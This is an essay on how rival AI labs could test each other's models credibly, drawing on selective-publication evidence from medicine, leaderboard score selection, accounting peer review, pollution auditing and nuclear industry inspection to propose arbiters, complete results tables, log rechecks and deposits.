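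A public list of the tests a lab ran is more useful than a promise to be open. If Lab A promises to publish "all significant findings", readers can't tell whether it kept its word. But if it publishes a list of 20 tests and reports on 14, anyone can ask about the other six.

A list of tests is not quite enough for rival labs, because the theory assumes that readers know what a silent party would want to hide. A seller hides bad news about its own product. A lab that tests a competitor might hide good news about the competitor's model, or bad news because the two labs are protecting each other. If Lab A lists a blackmail test but gives no result, readers can't tell whether Lab B's model behaved perfectly or terribly. So the labs also need a rule that they publish a result for every test on the list.

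### How five true results can mislead

Suppose two models are equally safe, and Lab A compares them on 20 independent tests. The difference between their failure rates on each test has a standard error of 2 percentage points, about what 450 prompts per model would give if both failed 10% of the time. The average difference over all 20 tests will be close to zero.

Lab A publishes only the five of its 20 tests on which Lab B's model did worst. If the true gap is zero and the results follow a bell curve, the worst result is on average 1.87 standard errors from the center, which here is a gap of 3.7 points. The next four average 2.8, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.5 points, so the mean gap across the five published tests is 2.4 points.

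The gap appears because Lab A has kept only the tests where Lab B's model was unlucky. Across all the tests, good and bad luck would normally cancel out in the average.

The result will also look reliable. If the five tests had been chosen in advance, their average would have a standard error of 2 ÷ √5, or about 0.9 points, so a gap of 2.4 points would be 2.7 standard errors from zero. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Bigger tests don't solve the problem. With four times as many prompts, the false gap would shrink to 1.2 points, but the standard error would also halve, so the result would look just as reliable.

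A reader who knows that Lab A ran 20 tests can do this calculation and see that 2.4 points is what two equal models would produce. Even a list of test names without scores would therefore help.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how to rank models when many scores are missing, tested a similar effect on real data. The researchers took known scores for 30 models and hid about three quarters of them. When they hid scores at random, models moved an average of 3.7 places from their position in the full ranking. The average rose to 5 places when high scores were much more likely to be kept, and to 6.6 when low scores were much more likely to be kept. This was a simulation, so it can't show how many scores companies hide, but it suggests that hiding scores selectively distorts a ranking more than hiding them at random.

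### What medical journals left out

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, and searched for the matching journal articles. They could measure what doctors were missing because the FDA had a full list of the trials. A drug company must register every trial it intends to use in support of an application, specify its methods in advance and report the results.

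| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented a success anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Of the 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as a success, nine left out the main result and two gave it less prominence than better-looking results. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to companies and researchers not submitting articles and how much to journals rejecting them.

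The FDA already had these results, but for the eight older drugs, the team had to get paper copies of the reviews from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA's complete list did little for doctors who relied on journals. If an arbiter kept its list of results private, that list would also do little for people who rely on the labs' reports.

Reporting improved after 2005, when the rules on registering trials and publishing results became stricter. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by about half. The rules may not explain all of the improvement, because the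 newer trials were also about three times as large and four drugs are a small sample.

Selective publication can still happen, as it did with vilazodone, one of the newer group. The FDA reviewed seven trials of the drug. Journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones. Turner and colleagues give public registry numbers for both positive trials but for none of the negative ones.

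Public plans and promises don't prevent omissions either, if nobody checks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing each article with the trial's earlier protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines requiring articles to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

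In their articles on the 67 trials, the researchers correctly reported only 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of more than five per trial. In all, 58 of the trials broke the guidelines. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, which is very little work compared with running one. An arbiter could check a lab's report against its list of tests in about the same time.

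### What wording does to readers

Medical researchers call misleading presentation "spin". *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, defines it as reporting that plays up a treatment's benefit, or distracts from the result, when the main outcome showed no significant difference. The definition applies whatever the motive, so a lab can object to a sentence in a rival's report without accusing the rival of dishonesty.

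Boutron and colleagues reviewed trials published in 2006 whose main result was not significant. They found spin in the conclusions of about 60% of the abstracts. More than 40% of the articles had spin in at least two sections of the main text, according to Global Family Doctor's *How much spin is there with nonsignificant results?* A later review of heart trials, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts. Its examples include emphasizing a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients in which the treatment happened to do well. A lab could do the same by reporting an overall tie and then emphasizing the one language in which its rival's model failed more often.

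Spin also changes what expert readers believe. In an experiment published in 2014, Boutron and colleagues gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials. Half the clinicians read versions with spin, and the rest read versions without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read spin rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 on average, compared with 2.9 for the others, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. They also thought the trials were less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem and still thought better of the treatment.

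Spin may have a larger effect on readers of news stories. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin in health news* tested 900 people. Readers of stories about laboratory research put the chance that the treatment would help patients at 7.5 out of 10 when the story contained spin and 5.8 when it didn't. The gap was about the same for stories about early trials in people. Most customers of AI companies will read about a safety comparison in a news story or a short summary, so the wording of that summary deserves as much negotiation as the tests.

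### Leaderboards and chosen benchmarks

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, provides a clear case of selective disclosure in AI. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Meta had 27 just before it released Llama 4. The paper was partly a complaint by a rival, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

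Choosing the best of many scores rewards luck, as in the example of the 20 tests. To show this, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that any company could test private versions under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also objected to a simulation that seemed to show gains of 100 points, because Singh and colleagues had picked the amount of random variation themselves. That objection is fair. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so the simulation is a poor guide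 to the size of the effect.

LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from the difference between the scores, even though it was due to luck.

The two sides' figures are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests, because the advantage from picking the best of many tested models depends mainly on how many people have voted. LMArena puts that advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical models will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The scores of Cohere's copies had a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would gain roughly 20 points.

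LMArena's best argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release and gradually reduce the effect of luck on its score. A safety report doesn't receive new data this way, so if a lab publishes the luckiest of several scores, the error stays until someone repeats the test.

Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to ban companies from withdrawing scores, and its operators have partly done so. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test many unreleased versions and withdraw them. If one of those models later comes out, the leaderboard labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. But once testing starts on a model that is already public, nobody can stop it, and the leaderboard publishes the score. Rival labs should copy the rule on public models.

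Companies also choose what to emphasize when they announce a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the tests that 11 developers highlighted in 139 announcements during 2025. Of the 231 tests, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and more than a third each appeared in only one announcement. Developers had helped create 36 of the tests they used on their own models.

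Labs also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming skill, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others called it a test of reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

None of the 231 tests dealt with safety, but Baack and colleagues left out the technical documents in which developers usually report safety results. A company that chooses which results to highlight isn't necessarily hiding the others. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for a small daily test of language models, makes the stronger claim that companies publish the tests on which a model does well and keep quiet about the rest. Even if companies hide nothing, a customer comparing two companies' models will find few tests that both report.

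### A results table with no missing rows

The labs can agree on the layout of the results table when they file their plan, before they have any results. The arbiter then fills it in from the logs. Every test that either lab started gets a row, and the main test comes first whatever its result. Part of a finished table might look like this.

| Test | Lab A's model failed | Lab B's model failed | Gap and margin of error | Status |
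|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (main test) | 10% | 11% | 1 point, ±3.2 | Complete |
| Blackmail | 2% | 3% | 1 point, ±1.9 | Complete |
| Sabotage of code | 5% | 10% | 5 points, ±11.5 | Stopped after 40 of 300 runs because of an API fault |
| Weapons instructions | 4% | 7% | 3 points, ±3.2 | Complete; arbiter withheld the prompts and answers |

The rule in the third row guards against a lab hiding early scores it dislikes. If stopped tests could go unpublished, the lab could claim a technical fault and end the test. Publishing the partial scores and the reason for stopping removes most of the benefit of doing this. The arbiter can also rerun the test.

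A complete table can still mislead. A lab might propose 50 trivial tests so that one alarming result gets lost among them, or average several tests into a single row that hides a bad score. The arbiter can limit the number of rows and publish the separate scores behind any average. A complete table also doesn't help if both labs chose mild tests.

Exploratory work needs its own shorter list, where each lab states which behaviors it searched for, how long it searched and what it found, even if it found nothing.

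### Releasing both reports together

Publishing on the same day, as the labs did in 2025, is not enough if either lab has already seen the other's draft. It is safer for both labs to give the arbiter their final scores and draft reports before either receives anything in return. If one lab then softens a finding in exchange for the same favor, the arbiter can see the change.

This rule lets a slow lab hold up a fast one. A lab expecting bad news might keep asking for another week until its new model is out and the old results no longer matter. The labs should fix the publication date before testing starts, and the arbiter should publish whatever it has on that date, with a note on what is missing and who was late. Fixing the date early also makes it harder to time a report for the week of a competitor's product launch or stock market listing.

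A tester should tell a model's owner about some findings at once, for example if a simple prompt makes a public model give out working instructions for a weapon. The arbiter can record the date of the warning so that the owner can't later claim to have found and fixed the problem by itself.

### One summary and separate dissents

In 2025 OpenAI advised people to read both labs' reports to get the full picture. That was good advice, but probably few people followed it, and nobody wrote a short joint account for those who didn't.

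The arbiter should write the joint summary, starting with the conclusion that the labs worded in advance. To limit spin, each comparison should give both rates, the gap in percentage points and the margin of error. For example, the summary could say "Lab B's model complied with 11% of harmful requests and Lab A's with 10%, a gap that chance could explain," but not "Lab B's model complied 10% more often," which omits both rates and the margin of error.

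A lab that disagrees with the summary can publish a signed dissent beside it, within a length limit that is the same for both labs. This lets the lab object without blocking the report, and readers can see who disagrees about what. Individual researchers should be able to publish dissents too, because a company's official position may hide a dispute among its staff.

Two labs that want to avoid trouble could agree on a summary too bland to dispute, such as "both models performed well overall, with areas for improvement", and publish no dissents. The arbiter should be free to reject such a sentence and to include each model's worst result in the summary, even if the labs object. A lab could also use its dissent to bury the main finding under technical complaints. The length limit helps prevent this, as does a rule that each lab must identify in its dissent the number or conclusion it thinks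 is wrong.

### A reply without a veto

The lab that owns a model should see the findings before the public does, so that it can catch mistakes. But it should not be able to stop publication or decide how the tester describes the results.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter correcting each of the 58 misreported trials. The journals could decide whether to print these corrections, and they published only 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* accepted most of them but took an average of 150 days to print them. Rival labs could not wait that long, since OpenAI replaced the models tested in 2025 within weeks. A lab's reply should appear beside the report on the day of release, without needing the other lab's approval.

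Two weeks is probably enough time to prepare one. The owner can use the first week to report factual errors, and the arbiter decides which of them to correct. The arbiter then publishes a list of every change between the draft and the final report, naming the lab that asked for each one. Readers could use the list to judge whether the owner's comments fixed mistakes or softened criticism.

An owner could still delay the report, for example by sending 200 small objections on the last day. The arbiter can deal first with objections that would change a number or a conclusion and leave the others for the published reply. If a serious objection needs a new test, the arbiter can release the report on time and mark the result as disputed.

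The tested model's owner can also use its reply to advertise a newer model. If it claims an improvement, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 in 2025, it should give the newer model's scores on the same tests or say that it hasn't run them.

### Using the results to sell models

Labs have less reason to shade results they can't use in advertising. The simplest rule would forbid both labs from mentioning the results in marketing. But this would also stop a salesperson from answering a customer's question about safety, and journalists would compare the models anyway.

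A narrower rule seems better, one that lets either lab quote the joint summary, but only in full and with a link to the table. Neither lab may pick out a row, combine rows into a new score or announce that it "won". The rule should cover investor presentations and executives' social media posts as well as advertisements, since a claim made there can be just as valuable to the lab.

A lab could also abuse this rule by calling any unwelcome public statement "marketing" and using the contract to silence a competitor's researchers, or its own. The contract should therefore say that it does not restrict scientific papers, evidence given to governments or warnings about public dangers. A company could still present an advertisement as a research post. The arbiter would have to judge such cases, and some will be hard to decide.

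### Withholding dangerous details

If a prompt gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the arbiter should publish neither the prompt nor the answer. The labs need to keep this exception small, because safety would give a lab a respectable excuse for hiding an embarrassing result.

The exception should cover prompts, answers and methods, but not scores. In the table above, readers can see that Lab B's model failed the weapons test 7% of the time without learning how to make it fail. The arbiter would publish a log entry for each item withheld, listing the test's name, the number of prompts and answers removed, the general reason, who made the decision and the date of the next review. A government institute or another outside expert could read the full material and confirm that the score is right.

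Either lab may ask the arbiter to withhold something, but neither should decide. Both might want the same material hidden, the model's owner to avoid embarrassment and the tester as a favor. An outside expert should therefore check a random sample of the withheld items and publish how many were dangerous. If most contain nothing a person could misuse, the labs are abusing the exception.

Occasionally even a score is risky to publish, because attackers who read that a model fails a certain kind of attack every time will know where to look. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Labs could delay a score in the same way, as long as the table includes its row from the start, with the date the score will be published. The arbiter would publish it on that date even if the model's owner had not finished the fix, unless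 an outside expert agreed that the danger was still too great. Each extension should need a new decision and a new log entry, because an owner could drag out a repair to keep a bad score hidden.

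## Holding rivals to the agreement

An arbiter can promise to publish every result on a fixed date, but a lab can still withhold its logs, miss a deadline or walk out. US law on drug trials contains a good rule that was barely enforced. Since 2007, the sponsors of many trials have had to post their results in a public registry, usually within a year of finishing, and the FDA can fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% in total. Reporting had not improved since mid-2018, and the government had collected no fines.

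Drug companies met the deadline more often than universities did, which suggests that many late sponsors were disorganized rather than hiding something. An arbiter often won't be able to tell which, so the penalty for lateness should not depend on proving a motive.

### Why labs that meet again go easy on each other

An arbiter who waits for complaints will catch hostility but miss mutual leniency, which neither lab has any reason to report.

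Suppose Lab A finds a serious fault in Lab B's model. Publishing it would win Lab A $10 million in new business and cost Lab B $50 million. If the labs will never test each other again, Lab A gains by publishing. But suppose Lab B would answer with an equally damaging report in the next round, and p is the chance that it gets to do so. Lab A then does better to keep quiet if

p × $50 million > $10 million,

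which is true whenever p is above 20%. If a second round is 90% likely and the same two labs take part, publishing brings in $10 million and costs an expected $45 million. The labs never need to discuss this. Economists use similar reasoning to explain how companies can keep prices high without meeting to fix them.

The figures are invented, and they leave out some reasons for candor, such as the embarrassment Lab A would face if someone else found a fault it had kept quiet about. But they suggest two remedies. The labs can change who tests whom, so that retaliation is less likely, or have someone else look for faults the tester didn't report.

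### Accountants who reviewed one another

US accounting firms reviewed one another for about 25 years. After scandals in the 1970s, their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up a program in which each firm had its work checked by another firm every three years. Reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of files and issued an opinion, which the AICPA published for firms that audited public companies. A firm could choose its reviewer, but two firms could not review each other, because the AICPA feared collusion. That rule would have barred the 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI.

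Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined 1,001 of these opinions and counted how many public-company clients each firm gained or lost the following year.

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% |
| Passed with at least one significant weakness | 507 | −0.3% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

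Almost 96% of the firms passed, but more than half of those passes came with a published list of weaknesses. Clients seem to have learned something from the opinions, because they had not been leaving the criticized firms in the year before the opinions, and they reacted only to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have audited accounts that the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found misleading.

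Reviewers gave less favorable opinions when the two firms competed, either because they were within 50 miles of each other or because both operated nationally. This could mean that competitors were too harsh or that other reviewers were too lenient. Hilary and Lennox worried about the second possibility, because clients might put too much trust in a clean opinion from a firm that didn't compete with the one it reviewed. They also read the letters that firms sent in after their reviews and found none that disputed the findings. They took this as a sign that the weaknesses were real, but it could also mean that reviewers left out the findings firms were most likely to dispute.

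Critics thought the program was too cozy, and in 2002 the board that monitored it acknowledged that many people summed it up as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". By then the energy company Enron had collapsed in an accounting scandal, and the telecoms company WorldCom soon followed. Arthur Andersen had audited both. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a review of 47 studies, notes that Andersen had passed a review by its competitor Deloitte & Touche in the same year. This shows that a ban on reciprocal reviews was not enough, though it doesn't prove that Deloitte was lenient. Deloitte checked procedures and a sample of files, and could honestly have missed the fraud.

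Firms also found ways around the program. Löhlein cites evidence that firms that received poor opinions were more likely to switch reviewers. In one survey, almost half of firms admitted working on the selected files before handing them over. A fifth could choose the files themselves, and most of those picked safe ones. An AI lab could similarly choose a friendly tester, or patch its model after learning which tests the tester planned to run.

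In 2002 Congress replaced peer review of public-company auditors with inspections by an independent board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Researchers have described the change as giving up expertise to gain independence. In one comparison, the board's inspectors reported more weaknesses than peer reviewers had. But partners at large audit firms thought the inspectors understood their methods less well than the firms' own internal reviewers did. Another study found no sign that clients changed auditors in response to the board's reports, possibly because the board publishes weaknesses in a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within a year.

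### Who picks and pays the auditor

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on about half of 473 plants over two years. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a separate team to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

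Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false pass.

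This experiment is the strongest evidence that changing incentives can make inspectors more honest, because it assigned the new rules to plants at random. It is less clear which rule caused the improvement, since the researchers introduced several together. The state could also randomly match many auditors with hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of labs build the most advanced models.

Duflo and colleagues traced the problem to plants choosing and paying their own auditors. A rival lab takes no fee from the model's owner, but the owner can reward a gentle report with better access or an equally gentle report in return. The equivalent reform would have an arbiter assign the tester, control its access to the model and repeat some of its tests.

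### Nuclear operators with a shared reputation

US nuclear operators have a more encouraging record. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. Other companies' chief executives learn the grades, and the industry's insurer uses them in setting premiums, but the public never sees them.

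US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though government regulators also tightened their rules and better-run companies bought weaker plants.

INPO needed the government's help with its most stubborn case. For years it privately criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives left.

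Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called nuclear plant operators "hostages of each other" because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI labs may feel the same way about a disaster. But in INPO's early years, most operators served separate regions, so they didn't gain customers when another operator's plant got a bad grade. AI labs sell to the same customers and would publish their findings. Fear of a shared disaster gives them a good reason to warn each other privately, but also a reason to keep those warnings from the public.

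### What the companies discussed in 2026

The draft contract between OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Information reported in September, mostly covered the companies' access to each other's released models. According to 华尔街见闻, the companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year as a set of tests for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. The reported terms don't include an arbiter, a duty to publish or a penalty, though the draft itself may.

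Nobody has reported why the companies dropped it. Ehsan guesses that the reasons were trade secrets, copying and legal liability, and any future agreement would have to deal with all three.

Elon Musk's proposals would give rivals more access but rely mostly on alarm and embarrassment for enforcement. In July, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk suggested early access for rivals and regular calls between the leading companies, with the government acting only if a lab ignored a problem a competitor had flagged. In September, Musk added that each lab could run its own test software on the others' unreleased models through an API and make that software open source. 华尔街见闻's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* (2026) reports that Musk compared the idea to Hollywood's film ratings, which the studios introduced to prevent government censorship.

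The labs have not gone nearly that far. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats but not their unreleased models, and Musk's xAI isn't a member. Musk's plan also leaves open who would decide whether a lab had fixed a flagged problem.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were discussing one before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to coordinate on testing. Later that month, they were hoping to launch it by early 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, through which US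 brokerage firms regulate themselves, but that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers.

FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and the SEC supervises it. The labs plan to go ahead without government oversight, so their body would lack the supervision that keeps FINRA honest. They had wanted a federal role, but a draft White House order stalled. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, 李 says the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself. Some people in the industry feared that the body would keep competitors out, especially developers of open models.

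### Copying, secrets, lawsuits and competition law

The owner's first worry is that a tester will train its own models on the answers it collects. Musk argues that the logs would expose this. They would expose a tester that asked for a million math solutions, but they can't show what it later did with answers to legitimate questions. Capping the number of answers helps less than one might expect, because in 2025 researchers greatly improved an open model's mathematics with only 1,000 worked examples from a Google model. It would be safer for the arbiter to store the answers and let the tester's staff read them only on the arbiter's computers, though this would slow down open-ended searches.

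A competitor that tests a model also learns where it is strong and where its safeguards break, which Ehsan compares to being handed a map. The labs could limit the damage by using a separate team of testers who agree not to work on competing products for, say, six months afterward. The labs would lose skilled developers from that work, because the people best at breaking models are usually also good at building them.

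Legal liability for ignoring a rival's written warning is harder to deal with. Ehsan argues that the first lab to accept testing takes on this risk while the others avoid it, so only a rule that binds every lab would be fair. But labs already accept written findings from outside evaluators, which create the same kind of record. A rival's warning may be more awkward because the rival could publicize it, but legal risk alone doesn't explain why labs would accept findings from outside evaluators and refuse them from rivals. A lab can also help its legal defense by recording what it did about each warning.

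Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage joint safety testing even when it is clearly beneficial. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, however, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. As described, the exemption would not obviously cover comparing how often two chatbots invent facts.

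Running tests is probably the least legally risky part of the agreement. The labs would face more legal risk if they agreed to delay releases, exchanged prices or shut out a smaller competitor. Even a sensible rule against using the results in advertising could cause trouble, because regulators distrust agreements between competitors about what they may tell customers. It would be safer for the arbiter to set that rule, and for the labs to limit it to misleading uses of the results.

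Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already have the tools to reassure labs. Labs can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favorable answer would be some comfort, but it wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

### Who should test whom

Labs could arrange the testing in several ways.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
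|---|---|---|
| Two labs alone | Needs only one contract | Each can punish the other for candor |
| A ring, where A tests B, B tests C and C tests A | A criticized lab can't retaliate directly | All three can go easy on the next in line |
| Random assignment | An owner can't choose a friendly tester | The same pairs soon meet again if there are few labs |
| A neutral arbiter who holds the logs | Someone outside can prove that a lab changed or hid results | Mild tests produce perfectly honest logs |
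| Independent or government evaluators | No competitor does the testing | They depend on labs for access |

A ring, in which no two labs test each other, applies the AICPA's rule to AI. Lab B can't answer Lab A's harsh report with one of its own, so p in the earlier sum falls to zero. But Lab B could still pressure Lab C, which tests Lab A, and three companies that all want to avoid bad news can keep up a bargain to soften their reports almost as easily as two can.

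Random assignment is less effective than it seems when there are few labs. Suppose each of five labs gets a random tester from the other four. If another round is 90% likely, Lab B has a 0.9 × 1/4 = 22.5% chance of testing Lab A next time. The expected cost to Lab A of publishing is 0.225 × $50 million, or about $11 million, which is still slightly more than the $10 million it would gain. With only three labs, the expected cost would be $22.5 million. Random assignment therefore needs either more labs than may be available or a second check on what the tester reports.

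An arbiter can provide that check but might become lenient too. An arbiter that the labs can dismiss after an unwelcome ruling is in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat. The labs should pay a fixed fee into a common fund and appoint the arbiter for several rounds, and neither should be able to end the appointment alone. An arbiter with a secure job may get careless, so it should publish its rulings and let an outside expert review some of them.

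### Whether outside evaluators make rivals unnecessary

If independent evaluators can do the work, involving a competitor may not be worth the trouble. Outside evaluators have no product to promote and little use for stolen answers, and labs have already given some of them better access than the 2026 draft offered a rival. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that government institutes can also draw on national security information that labs lack. CEPA also warns that labs could face a confusing mix of overlapping tests if every government develops its own.

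But evaluators also depend on the labs. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. It lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which it produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. An evaluator can test those without permission, but it needs a company's cooperation to see an American lab's model before release. METR could therefore lose something by upsetting a lab, though this doesn't show that it has softened any finding.

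It is also hard to find experts who understand these models well and have no ties to the companies that make them. 李 reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, was on a list of possible scientific advisers to the labs' planned standards body, though the organizers had not yet approached everyone on it.

A rival lab has the expertise, its own computers and a strong motive to find faults. The accounting evidence partly supports using rivals as testers, since competitors issued tougher opinions and the inspectors who replaced them knew less about the firms' methods. But the same motive can lead a lab to exaggerate faults, and labs that test each other repeatedly can come to prefer keeping quiet about what they find.

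Each lab could write tests and suggest weaknesses to look for, while an independent evaluator runs every test on both models and publishes the scores. A lab could then find a fault in its rival's model without controlling how the public hears about it. But it would have to reveal some of its best test methods to the evaluator, and it might hold those back. The evaluator should therefore also run its own tests, especially if both labs' suggestions look mild.

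### Rechecking the logs

The 2026 draft's promise to keep none of the other lab's data would have made cheating hard to prove. That promise protects the model's owner from copying, but if the tester deletes the answers, nobody can later compare them with the published results. The arbiter should receive its own copy of each prompt and answer as the test runs, much as the Transparent Psi Project deposited its data.

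A program can then compare every short answer with the arbiter's copy. Some checks need a person, for instance to see whether a lab's summary of a long transcript left out something important. The arbiter can do these on a random sample. Suppose a lab has altered 10 of its 1,505 logs and the arbiter rechecks 150. The chance that all 10 escape is

(1,355 ÷ 1,505) × (1,354 ÷ 1,504) × … × (1,346 ÷ 1,496) ≈ 0.35,

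so the arbiter has about a 65% chance of catching at least one. To raise this to 95%, it would have to recheck about 390 logs.

Rechecking 150 logs is more likely to catch a large fraud than a small one. To move a model's failure rate by 3 percentage points, a lab would have to alter about 45 logs, and the arbiter would catch at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Altering 10 logs moves the rate by only 0.7 points, which rarely changes a comparison. But if those 10 contained the only answers that gave usable instructions for a weapon, altering them would hide the most important finding in the test. The arbiter should therefore recheck every log that a grader or program flags as dangerous, plus a random sample of the rest.

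None of this catches a tester that asked easy questions and recorded the answers faithfully. To find this leniency, an independent evaluator has to test the same model with harder prompts and compare the results. The arbiter could also keep a public record of serious faults that others later find in each model, and note whether the rival had tested for them. One missed fault means little, but a tester that repeatedly missed faults in one partner's models while finding them in everyone else's would need to explain why.

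### Making a breach expensive

Catching a lab does little good if nothing happens next. Each lab could leave a deposit with the arbiter before testing starts. Suppose a lab would gain $10 million from altering 10 logs, and the arbiter has a 65% chance of catching it. If caught, the lab gains nothing and loses its deposit, D. Cheating is a losing bet on average if

0.65 × D > 0.35 × $10 million,

or D is more than about $5.4 million. A lab preparing for a huge stock market listing might have far more than $10 million at stake, so the deposit would have to be larger, or the arbiter would have to recheck more logs.

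The contract should set the penalty for each type of breach in advance. For a late report, the arbiter could deduct a fixed sum from the deposit for each day of delay, whatever the reason. A lab that altered logs or withdrew after testing had begun could lose its whole deposit, with a right of appeal to an outside panel. The arbiter would also describe the breach at the top of the joint summary, which may worry a lab more than losing the money.

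The penalty for leniency needs more care. The arbiter could hold part of each deposit for a year and keep it if the logs show that the tester saw a serious fault and didn't report it. It should not fine testers for faults they honestly missed. A lab that feared such a fine would report every trivial oddity in its rival's model, and readers would struggle to find the serious faults.
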